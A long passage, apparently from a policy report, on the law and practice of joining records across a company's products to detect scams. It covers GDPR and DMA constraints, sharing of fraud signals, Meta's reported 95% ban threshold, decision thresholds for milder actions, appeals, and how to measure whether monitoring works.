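Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company considers how closely the purposes are connected, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Comparing the cards that two accounts paid with is fairly close to ordinary billing, so it is more likely to be compatible than searching people's medical questions for signs that they might also run a dishonest ad. A company is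 safer if it tells users from the start that it compares certain records across products to prevent fraud.

The company also needs one of six legal grounds for using the data. For fraud prevention, it usually relies on *legitimate interests*, which the GDPR's introductory text expressly connects with preventing fraud. The EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, sets out three conditions for relying on this ground in the final version of its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), dated 10 November 2026. All three must hold, and the company must assess them before it starts using the data.

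1. **The interest is lawful, clear and current.** "Preventing investment fraud that reaches people through our ads" would probably qualify. "Keeping our products safe" may be too vague.
2. **The company needs the data.** If comparing web domains would catch the invented course just as well as reading students' chats, the company can't justify reading the chats on this ground.
3. **People's rights don't outweigh the interest.** This depends on how the joining affects people, what they could reasonably expect, and which safeguards limit the damage.

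The regulators' 2024 draft was strict about fraud prevention. It told companies to specify the type of fraud and the data they needed to prevent it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, finds that the final version softens the board's general position but leaves some ambiguities.

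People can object to processing that relies on this ground, but a company with compelling reasons may continue. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically banning a florist whose income depends on ads could be such a decision, which is another reason to have a person review a joined file.

Private messages between people have extra protection under the EU's ePrivacy rules. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that where those rules cover the processing, a company can't rely on the GDPR's legal grounds instead. So even if a messaging service doesn't encrypt its chats, its owner can't assume that an interest in stopping fraud lets it read them. A conversation with an AI assistant is probably different because no other person is involved, but the distinction is less clear for assistants built into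 messaging apps.

#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act adds a stricter rule for *gatekeepers*, the very large platforms that the European Commission designates, including Meta and Google's owner Alphabet. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services, or to use that personal data in another service that it provides separately. Core platform services include social networks, messaging, search engines, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

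Asking customers to consent to a fraud check across products won't help a company catch scammers, because most honest customers might agree but a sensible scammer would refuse.

Article 5(2) has no general exception for fraud prevention. It lets a gatekeeper proceed without consent on three of the GDPR's grounds: a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, or a public task. These don't include legitimate interests, the ground most companies would rely on. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, thinks the legal-obligation ground typically covers network security, service integrity and fraud detection. The European Commission and EDPB's draft *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025) accept that ground for security under certain conditions. Fraud prevention therefore qualifies only if another law requires the gatekeeper to do it.

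The rule on using data in another service applies to services that the gatekeeper provides separately, and the draft treats services differently if they support each other. Meta could argue that its ad review supports its ad system, but would find it harder to make the same argument about Instagram and WhatsApp. The Act also distinguishes end users from business users, so comparing two advertisers' web domains should raise fewer problems than searching for the same domain in a customer's private records.

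These questions remained open for much of 2026. In a letter of 5 May, EDPB chair Talus (2026) still described the joint guidelines as a draft. OpenAI has more freedom than Meta for now. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Act has no category for generative AI, but because it covers search engines, they think designating ChatGPT as a gatekeeper is no longer far-fetched.

### Laws that push companies to act

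Other laws require companies to act against scams, which gives them reasons to combine their records. Several of these laws are still taking effect, and few were written with AI assistants in mind.

| Law | Main duty | Position in late 2026 | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including illegal content | In force; ChatGPT's deadline is January 2027 | ChatGPT's search, and possibly its chat |
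| EU Payment Services Regulation | Platforms that ignore notices of fraudulent content may have to repay banks that refunded victims | Negotiators agreed on it in November 2025; a transition period delays the duties | No separate rule for AI; depends on the type of service |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | Act passed in February 2025; binds each sector after a minister designates it | First planned group covers social media, messaging and paid search ads |
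| UK Online Safety Act | Services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud | Main duties in force since March 2025; those on fraudulent ads await a code | Chatbots that search several websites or let users share content |
| UK reimbursement rules | Banks and payment firms refund many victims, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 | None |
| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | Designated services must follow anti-scam codes, and the authorities can issue orders | In force | First group included Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, but no AI assistant |
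| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | Banks and telecom companies cover some phishing losses if they neglect set duties | In force since December 2024 | None |

The deadline in the first row comes from the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and corrects the end-of-November date that Stanciuc reported. Vermeulen and Lemoine say OpenAI will have to cover its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of its ads. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would bring it into the assessment even if the designation covers only search.

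Article 35 lists measures a company might take, such as changing its ad system, strengthening internal detection and cooperating with other companies. Joining records could be part of any of these, but the article doesn't require it.

#### Whether a duty creates permission

A gatekeeper could argue that it needs no consent to join records against scams, because Europe's Digital Services Act obliges it to reduce the risk of illegal content and the Digital Markets Act allows it to join records under a legal obligation.

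The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains in its summary of the 2025 draft guidelines that the Digital Services Act creates no new legal ground, although the legal-obligation ground can cover what is strictly necessary to assess and reduce risks. Article 8 of the Act prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or send. Meta could therefore defend checking the WhatsApp number behind an ad it has removed for fraud, but it would have a much weaker case for permanently matching every Instagram user with every WhatsApp user.

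For a company that isn't a gatekeeper, the duties help in another way. Wünschelbaum argues that what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what the law requires of the company holding their data. If the law requires OpenAI to reduce fraud in its ads, users have more reason to expect some checking.

The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) appeared in September 2026. It says that a company that identifies systemic risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people's privacy. The EDPB's report on the public consultation (2026) records support for using legitimate interests as the legal ground for voluntary investigations of illegal content. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that the earlier draft advised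 safeguarding accuracy in such investigations and avoiding automated decisions with legal effects.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies use personal data to detect or prevent crime without weighing their interest against the person's rights in each case, but the use must still be necessary.

#### Incentives from payments and reporting

The EU payments reform could change companies' behaviour more than a general duty would, because companies that ignore a warning would face a cost. A platform would therefore want to send a notice about a scam ad to everyone who can act on it, including whoever runs its messaging service. The reform also requires the largest platforms and search engines to check that advertisers of financial services have permission to offer them. The invented course might avoid that check because its ad offers lessons and doesn't mention a fund.

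Australia's framework goes further on sharing by requiring the companies it covers to report useful intelligence about scams to the regulator, which can pass it to others. These companies also get up to 28 days of legal protection for proportionate steps to disrupt a suspected scam while they investigate. Fines under the framework can exceed A$50 million.

The British and Singaporean rules that make banks or telecom companies pay give banks a strong reason to send information to the AI company. But they give the AI company no direct reason to act, even if an operator used its products at every stage before the payment.

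### Ways to join less

All these laws favour a company that can get the same result with less personal data, but each way of using less data loses information that an investigator might have used.

| Method | In the invented course | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | The chat team passes on a score of 0.4 instead of the translated message | The contradiction between lessons and a fund, and the chance to check the score |
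| Hashed identifiers | Teams compare coded versions of domains and phone numbers | Similar but not identical domains |
| Short retention | The company deletes the chat after 30 days | The chance to reread an early conversation |
| Separated access | An analyst needs approval to open chats | Speed |
| Checks on the device | The student's phone warns about the adviser | A record that the company can connect to the ad, unless the student reports it |

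A *hash* turns text into a code of fixed length. The same domain always produces the same code, so two teams can find a match without exchanging lists. Hashing alone protects phone numbers poorly, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer that hashed a billion a second would get through them all in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but whoever holds the key still can, so the GDPR still treats the codes as personal data when the company holds them.

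Scores are even more compact, but they lose more information. An analyst could not recover the mismatch between the lessons and the fund from scores of 0.4 and 0.3. Scores are therefore better for deciding which records to open than as a substitute for the records.

The company could combine several of these methods:

1. Each product extracts web domains, payment accounts and business phone numbers and replaces them with keyed codes. It keeps these for 90 days and deletes the text of ordinary chats after 30.
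2. A separate system looks for codes that appear in several products alongside at least a moderate risk score. It doesn't see names or messages.
3. When it finds a match, an analyst opens the ad and the web pages first, which any member of the public could read.
4. If these raise a real suspicion, a second person can approve access to particular chats for a limited time. The system records who opened what.

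If forty days passed between Daniel's first chat and the payment page, the company would already have deleted the chat. But the codes would still connect the course page with the later accounts, and the two public pages would still show the mismatch. The design would fail if the adviser never mentioned a domain, phone number or payment account, as in an influence operation that only copies text.

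Microsoft uses something like the fourth step for its Azure service. Employees who review flagged text must use secured computers and get a manager's approval for temporary access. Reviewers for customers' systems in the European Economic Area are also located there. Waiting for approval could use up much of the time available to respond to a fast break-in, so a company could allow emergency access in those cases and review each use afterwards.

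### Sharing with other companies and the police

Even a perfect internal detection system would lack information that other companies have. OpenAI's investigation in the Poipet case started with a lead from WhatsApp. Companies now routinely share such leads through several programs.

Google and two non-profit organisations launched the Global Signal Exchange in October 2024 to share web addresses and other signs of scams. In the pilot, Google contributed more than 100,000 web addresses of dishonest merchants and received more than a million signals. Web addresses are suitable for sharing because several companies can check them independently and they needn't identify a victim.

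The Tech Coalition's Lantern does similar work on child sexual exploitation. Potapov reports more than two million signals and over 350,000 enforcement actions, or about one action for every six signals. This ratio doesn't measure precision, because one signal may lead to actions at several companies, and many correct signals concern accounts the receiving company doesn't have.

Banks have some of the most useful information, because they hear from people who have already lost money. In 2024 Meta reported that British banks had shared 185 web addresses in a trial of its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange. The addresses led Meta to a network of about 20,000 accounts selling fake concert tickets. In a similar trial in Australia, 102 reports led Meta to remove more than 9,000 pages and 8,000 AI-generated celebrity scams. Meta chose which results to publish, so other reports may not have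 uncovered any scams.

The largest recent figure, 3.7 million scammers' accounts, comes from Meta's work with the Singapore police. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026), an AFP story from September, reports that the force had been helping Meta's investigators identify whole "ecosystems" of scammers. The total doesn't show how many of the accounts Meta would have found alone, or how many had ever contacted a victim.

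#### How errors spread

A wrong signal can do more damage when companies share it than when it stays inside one company. Suppose a bank mistakenly reports a florist's domain. The ad platform suspends the florist and shares the domain again. A chat company then sees two reports and treats them as independent, although both come from the bank's mistake. If each report would normally multiply the odds of fraud by ten, the chat company would multiply them by 100 when the evidence supports at most ten.

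To prevent this, each signal needs to include its original source, its date, the reason for it and an expiry date. When the bank withdraws its report, every company that received the signal should get the correction. Each company should also check the signal against its own evidence before acting, because a domain may have changed owners or belong to a hacked business.

Sharing a domain is much easier to justify than sharing a conversation, because the bank can stop payments to the fund without seeing Daniel's chats, and the AI company doesn't need a victim's bank statement to examine a web page.

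#### What the police can have

European law normally lets a company pass on evidence of a suspected offence in an individual case, but it treats a permanent collection of data for the police differently. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company can't generally claim preventing and prosecuting crime as its own legitimate interest in order to share information with the police. It can share data when a law requires it to. The AI company could therefore report the invented course once it found it, but shouldn't keep every customer's chats in case the police want them later.

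Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* announces advice on how to make these reports. Ordinary fraud would rarely require a report, but the apparent detention of workers in the Poipet network might require one if the service counted as a hosting service and the case had a connection with the EU.

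### The case against company-wide surveillance

A critic can accept that joined records catch scammers and still object that the company would have to watch everyone to find very few people. In the earlier example, operators held 10,000 of the 100 million accounts, so 9,999 of every 10,000 accounts in the joined system would belong to innocent people. An advertiser's record or an agent's work reveals much less than a private chat, but together they could show who a person is, what worries them and what they plan to do next.

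The harm doesn't depend on an employee reading any of it. A woman may decide not to ask about leaving a violent husband if she thinks her questions might end up in a file with her business account. A promise to use the system only against fraud also may not last. Once the system exists, a government can demand that the company use it to look for protesters, or a new manager can find it useful for selling ads. Careful operators will move to models on their own computers, so the people still being watched will be even more likely to be innocent.

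Civil-liberties groups have raised related concerns in Europe. In the EDPB's consultation, non-governmental organisations asked for clear limits on surveillance technologies. *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission* (York, 2026) presents the two groups' comments on "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. The groups have long wanted the Digital Services Act to protect free expression, and their concern also applies to signal sharing because public bodies, including police units, can become trusted flaggers.

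Companies already combine data for advertising, as OpenAI does when it uses past chats to choose ads. Defenders of monitoring often cite this, but it is a poor argument, because a person who dislikes the first use has no reason to accept a second, and a wrongful ban does more harm than an unwanted ad.

A better reply is that the victims also have a claim to protection, and they usually don't know that the company holds evidence about the people robbing them. Refusing to join any records would leave them unprotected for the sake of everyone else's privacy. It might also increase the pressure for identity checks on every user, which could be more intrusive than comparing a few domains. A company can start with ads and web pages, which were meant for strangers to see, and open private chats only when those give it a reason to.

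This reply is convincing for a system that compares a few business identifiers, opens private content case by case and can't pass its results to the ads team, but it doesn't justify a permanent profile of each user across all products. The law also favors the more limited system, since a company has to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't work as well. Technical limits matter more than policy here, because a company can change its policy quickly but can't search chats it has already deleted.

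An outside assessor could ask how many innocent people's private records employees open for each campaign they stop. CrowdStrike's trial, which covered the use of a security product, produced between six and seven false alerts for each real case. At the same rate in a chat assistant, employees would read the conversations of six or seven innocent people for every operator they found. The company should have to explain why evidence from the ads and web pages wasn't enough.

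## Deciding when to act and which stage to stop

Suppose an analyst has lawfully linked the ad, the course page and the payment page of the invented investment course, and estimates an 80% chance of fraud. Whether the company should act depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

Let *C* be the cost of acting against an honest customer and *M* the cost of leaving a fraud alone. If the probability of misuse is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

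*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a wrongful ban and a missed fraud are equally bad, the company should act when the probability of fraud is above 50%. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the company should act above 80%. A 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95.

*M* covers only the harm that acting now would prevent. It excludes money that students have already paid and money that the operator would still take by opening a new account. The rule also works only if *p* is a true probability. If only 80% of the advertisers that a system scores at 95% are fraudsters, a company that sets its threshold at 95% is really using an 80% threshold.

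### Meta's 95% threshold

The best public evidence of how a large company decides when to act comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes have republished the prize-winning reporting in full. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Likely scammers with lower scores could keep advertising, but under a policy called "penalty bids" they had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions.

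If a wrongful ban costs an honest business $5,000, a 95% threshold makes sense only if a missed fraudster costs victims about $263. One victim of an investment scam can lose many times that. But this comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because advertisers below 95% still paid a higher price as a penalty. A ban therefore has to be better than charging the higher price, which is harder to show than that it is better than taking no action.

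Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, disputed several of the findings.

| In the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Bans at 95%, higher prices below that | Higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
| At least eight flags for financial fraud before a ban on a small advertiser; more than 500 strikes for some large ones without one | Reuters reports no specific reply |
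| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Scams and other banned ads would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue; targets of 7.3% for 2025, 6% for 2026 and 5.8% for 2027 | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads; the true figure was lower |
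| Leaders chose to act only when regulation was coming | That is not company policy |
| Meta disbanded a team that had halved the share of banned ads from China | The team was always temporary, and Mark Zuckerberg did not order its end |

Stone declined to give a corrected figure for the 10.1%. He said that the documents presented a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how reassuring a fall in reports is. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports users made each week about scammers sending messages, and people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens.

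### Three different failures

The failures by Meta that these documents describe have at least three causes: too little evidence, rules that don't cover the conduct, and unwillingness to pay for enforcement. Cross-product monitoring would properly fix only the lack of evidence.

#### Too little evidence

Suppose Meta's ad system estimates a 70% chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, which is odds of 7 to 3. The ads open a chat with a WhatsApp number that several people have reported for demanding deposits. If 30% of fraudulent advertisers' numbers attract such reports but only 3% of honest advertisers' numbers do, the reports multiply the odds by ten. The new odds are 70 to 3, or about 96%. Meta could now ban this advertiser without lowering its threshold.

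The same check would help some honest advertisers, because a number with no reports lowers the probability from 70% to about 63%. The result is sensitive to errors in the ratio. If customers of slow but honest shops file similar reports and the true ratio is five, the probability reaches only 92%. The ratio needed from the second product depends on the starting probability. An advertiser at 90% needs a ratio of about two, and one at 50% needs 19.

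Missing evidence probably doesn't explain the strike counts. If each flag had a 50% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, five flags would give a 97% chance that at least one was correct. The errors won't be independent, since a legitimate broker could set off the same faulty rule 500 times. But an employee could read 20 of those 500 ads in an afternoon and see whether the flags were right, without any records from another product.

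#### Rules that don't cover the conduct

In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, in the words of an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies.

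Some of these cases may also have lacked evidence, because an ad for fake tickets can look exactly like an ad for real ones. Complaints from buyers would help in such cases. But a reviewer who has proof of a deception still needs a rule against it. In another case, staff found $250,000 of crypto scam ads from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said Meta removed those ads for other reasons. Fixing this problem requires a better rule, such as one against deceiving people for money in any product.

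#### Unwillingness to pay for enforcement

The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million for the first half of 2025. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads it considered riskiest, so the limit, if strictly applied, would have let the team remove less than 4% of those ads by value. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake. If half of the blocked revenue came from honest advertisers, the team could have removed about 1.9% of the riskiest scam ads by value. Better evidence that cut the honest share to a tenth would have raised that figure only to about 3.5%.

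Meta's targets give Stone's reply some support. Cutting banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue within a year is hard under a strict 0.15% limit, although other advertisers would buy some of the freed ad space.

The China figures are harder to explain away. In the second half of 2024, Meta's special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue. After Meta disbanded the team and began admitting new Chinese ad agencies again, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Meta evidently could find many more of these ads than it was removing. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had produced $28 million of banned ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind most of the accounts, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

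The threshold rule fails for a company that counts only its own money. Removing an advertiser costs it the same revenue whether the advertiser is honest or not, and the only benefit is avoiding a penalty. Acting pays if *p* times the penalty exceeds the revenue. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion exceeded the cost of any likely settlement over scam ads, and another document put anticipated penalties at up to $1 billion. On those figures, acting wouldn't pay even at a probability of 100%, so a perfect monitor wouldn't change the company's decision.

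### Raising the company's cost of a miss

Regulators can change that calculation by raising the penalty. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), investigators found on 3 December 2026 that millions of scam ads had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission faults Meta for not properly assessing the risk and lacking measures to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, exchange warnings with banks, and give human reviewers enough training and resources.

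*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. The company can still respond before any final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. The only two fines under the Act so far have been far smaller: €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026).

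American victims have had less success. Several sued Meta over ads that led to penny-stock groups on WhatsApp. The legal scholar Goldman (2026) follows their cases in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Section 230 is the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In March, a federal judge in California refused to apply it in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written part of the ads. The same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs blamed Meta for amplifying ads that the scammers had written themselves.

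The judge in *Bouck* also rejected the argument that Meta didn't know about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads. In the judge's view, Meta chose to use the software and so couldn't plead ignorance. Goldman objects that this skips the question of when a machine's result counts as a company's knowledge. In June the judge nonetheless dismissed the case under a federal law that bars many state-law class actions over securities fraud, and in July another judge of the same court used that law against two similar suits. As Goldman describes them, none of these rulings decided whether Meta should have connected the ads with the WhatsApp groups.

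Other cases could still raise the cost. In September, a German court held that Meta can be liable for other people's fake ads and ordered it to remove them and pay damages (The News International, *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads*, 2026). Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta over scam ads in May (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements*, 2026), and Rhode Island did the same in October (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Meta answered one suit by saying that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading post from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

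### Actions short of a ban

A company usually has options between a ban and doing nothing. The table applies the threshold rule to six actions against the invented course. The dollar figures are made up, and each threshold is for taking the action rather than doing nothing.

| Action | Cost if the school is honest | Loss prevented if it is a fraud | Act above | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
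| Warn students | $100 | $1,000 | 9% | Easy, though some students won't return |
| Slow the accounts | $300 | $2,000 | 13% | Easy |
| Break the handoff by disabling the link to the payment page | $500 | $4,000 | 11% | Easy, apart from a few lost sales |
| Hold payments for a week | $1,000 | $8,000 | 11% | Fairly easy if the school can wait for its money |
| Suspend advertising | $4,000 | $5,000 | 44% | Possible, but the enrolment season may be over |
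| Ban from every product | $40,000 | $9,000 | 82% | Hard, since customers and staff may have left |

A milder action can need more evidence than a harsher one. Slowing the accounts is milder than disabling the link, but it has the higher threshold here because it prevents less of the loss.

To choose between the actions, the company subtracts the expected cost of a mistake from the expected loss prevented. At a 60% chance of fraud, holding payments has the highest net benefit, $4,400 (60% of $8,000 minus 40% of $1,000). Suspending the ads has a net benefit of $1,400, and a ban has a negative net benefit. The company could also warn students when it holds payments, since a student who knows about the doubts may decide not to pay.

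The threshold for a ban also rises when a good alternative exists. Compared with doing nothing, a ban is worth imposing above 82%. Compared with holding payments, it prevents only another $1,000 of losses and adds $39,000 to the cost of a mistake, so it is worth imposing only above 97.5%. Meta could defend its 95% threshold the same way if penalty bids prevented most of the harm. Stone said that scam reports declined, but Reuters quotes no figure. A scammer who takes thousands of dollars from each victim can probably afford a more expensive ad. Meta also keeps the higher price, which gives it a reason to leave the case unresolved.

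Temporary measures need an end date, a person who will review the case before then, and a sensible default in the meantime. Meta gave the large Chinese agencies a protection it called "mistake prevention", which kept ads flagged by its systems up until a human reviewed them. The review could take days or never happen. According to one document, this gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. Pausing each flagged ad for up to a day would have cost an honest advertiser at most a day of sales and given Meta a reason to review the ad quickly.

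Occasionally *C* is almost zero. A hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a crypto scheme to her friends. She reported it repeatedly, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former colleague told her he had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment. The owner herself was asking Meta to stop the account, so freezing its posts would have harmed hardly anyone even if the reports had been wrong. A freeze would be safer than deletion, because a jealous ex-partner could pretend to be a hacked owner.

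Agents and influence operations need different versions of these actions. If an agent's break-in may take three hours, the company could pause it for 20 minutes while someone checks whether the network's owner has consented. That would delay an honest penetration tester only briefly. With political comments, *M* is very hard to estimate and a mistake silences a real person, so limiting automated posting makes more sense than removing opinions, at least until there is evidence such as a posting quota or a work report.

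### Which stage to stop

By the time the analyst has a good case against the course, some of the 90 students may already be talking to the adviser. Taking down the ad would keep new people out but wouldn't help these students, so the company should stop the payments first. It should take down the ad soon after, because the adviser can set up another payment page elsewhere and text people the address. OpenAI bans ads that link directly to chats, which breaks that handoff in advance for every advertiser. A company can also break a single handoff in a case like this one.

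Acting at one stage may warn the operator, who can then delete files and move to new accounts. Investigators therefore sometimes prefer to watch until they have found everything, but victims can keep losing money in the meantime. If one student pays a deposit every two days, five students lose their deposits during a ten-day investigation. A hold on payments reduces the harm of waiting without necessarily alerting the operator, especially if every new seller has one, because the operator then has no reason to see it as a warning.

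The company also has to check whether the harm moves elsewhere. In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers in countries that required it cut scam ads there by as much as 29%. But when Taiwan blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's system showed that advertiser's ads more often in other countries, and Meta admitted in an internal document that the harm would move with them. The same could happen between products if the ads team rejects the course and nobody tells the team that runs the API. For *M*, the company should count only the losses it prevents overall, not those that move to another country or product.

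### Who owns the case

Someone needs the authority to make these decisions for all the products at once. The owner of a path on the product map knows how people get from one product to another, but each case also needs an owner, from when evidence is first joined across products until the last appeal. Otherwise the ads team may suspend the advertiser while the API team, which has seen only a mildly suspicious chatbot, leaves Daniel running.

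If strikes are counted separately for each account, an operator can avoid a ban by using several accounts. For example, if eight flags trigger a ban, an operator with four accounts can collect seven on each, 28 in total, without losing any account. A case owner who has good evidence that one operator runs the accounts can count the flags together, but should first check that they aren't repeated reports of the same incident.

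The owner also needs the authority to impose a hold or suspension without the sales team's approval. In the Chinese case, Meta's safety staff proposed closing a small portion of the 800 accounts, worth $2.8 million a month in banned ads. Human reviewers had already found that these accounts overwhelmingly ran such ads, but the safety staff still wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. The owner should consult sales staff, who may know useful things about a customer, but they shouldn't be able to block the decision, because their targets depend on the revenue.

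A second person should agree to the most severe actions. The owner can write down, in a page or so, the evidence from each product, the estimated probability, the milder actions available and why they aren't enough. A reviewer who later hears an appeal can see the basis for the decision.

### Appeals and company-wide bans

A quick appeal lowers *C*, so the company can act sooner against real fraud. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a business $500 a day, and suspending a fraudulent one prevents $5,000 of losses. If appeals take two days, a mistake costs $1,000 and the threshold is 17%. If they take 60 days, a mistake costs $30,000 and the threshold is 86%.

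Meta's appeals seem to work much less well than the two-day version. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 complaints across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress had mostly failed. People who got their accounts back quickly had less reason to contact the group, so these complaints don't measure how often appeals fail.

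On 30 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced binding changes that Meta must make within four months. Users who challenge a moderation decision will get a text box and can attach up to three files, for example to prove that a Facebook page belongs to them. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine those files and how much of the review will be automated. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Of all these changes, deadlines would lower *C* the most.

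A mistaken ban does the most harm when it covers every product. Suppose a freelance web developer built the course's payment page for a fixed fee, without knowing what it was for. She advertises her business with the same company, runs customer-service bots for four clients on its API, and keeps years of notes in its chat assistant. A full ban would take away her work and shut down her four clients' bots. She might also lose the messages that prove she was only a contractor.

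The evidence against her is weaker than the evidence against the course. If the company is 97% sure that the course is a fraud, and 90% sure that she belongs to the group behind it if it is, the chance that she is an operator is about 87%. That is below the 95% threshold, which the course meets, so each account needs its own decision. A company that automatically bans every linked account will repeat what seems to have happened to the YouTube creators who lost their channels over a stranger's copyright strikes.

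The company could disable the payment page at once and stop her from building new ones, but leave her clients' bots running while a reviewer asks her for the contract. If it bans her from everything, she should still be able to download her own files, unless they contain stolen data, and to appeal without logging in. The person who hears the appeal shouldn't be the one who imposed the ban. The company should tell her which page caused the ban, but not which signals linked her to the others, since an operator could use that list to avoid detection. If she wins, the company should restore all her accounts together and correct the record that linked her to the fraud, or another monitor may use it to ban her again.

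## Testing whether the monitoring works

Meta answered the European Commission's findings about scam ads partly by pointing to the 159 million it had removed in a year. A figure like this is hard to interpret because it rises both when a company gets better at catching scams and when there are more scams to catch.

Suppose scammers place a million ads on a platform in one year, and the platform removes 60% of them. The next year they place two million, and it removes 45%. Removals rise from 600,000 to 900,000, even though enforcement has got worse. The number of scam ads left up nearly triples, from 400,000 to 1.1 million.

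Counts of banned accounts also depend on how many accounts each operator uses. Banning the Claude reseller would add more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to the total, while stopping the invented investment course would add four. A company that wanted a high count would go after operators with many disposable accounts.

The number of user reports depends on how easy reporting is. Meta has to simplify reporting in the EU by the end of March 2027, so reports there may well rise next year even if the number of scams stays the same. Reports could also fall without any drop in scams if a company made its reporting form harder to find.

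### What to measure instead

The basic unit of measurement should be the campaign. For each campaign the company learns about, it should record whether its monitor caught the campaign, how long that took, how many people the operator had reached by then and how much money those people had lost.

Campaign recall can be misleading without the other figures. Suppose ten courses like the invented one would each take money from 25 students. One monitor catches eight of them, each after the 20th payment. Another catches only six, but each after the second payment. With the first monitor, 210 students lose money, compared with 112 with the second.

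Each kind of misuse needs its own measure of harm. For a break-in, it might be the number of systems the agent entered or records it copied before the company stopped it. For an influence operation, the number of views is a reasonable start, though it is a poor measure of the harm from harassment aimed at one person.

The company also has to count the harmless people it affected and record how long each was affected. The count includes people who depend on a banned customer, such as the freelance web developer's four clients.

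Finally, each alert takes analysts' time. At an hour per alert and the 13% precision of CrowdStrike's trial, finding one real case takes about 7.7 hours. Limited review time can also lower recall. If the monitor produces 1,000 alerts a week and the team can read only 400, the team misses any campaign that appears only in the other 600, even though the software flagged it.

### Replaying known cases

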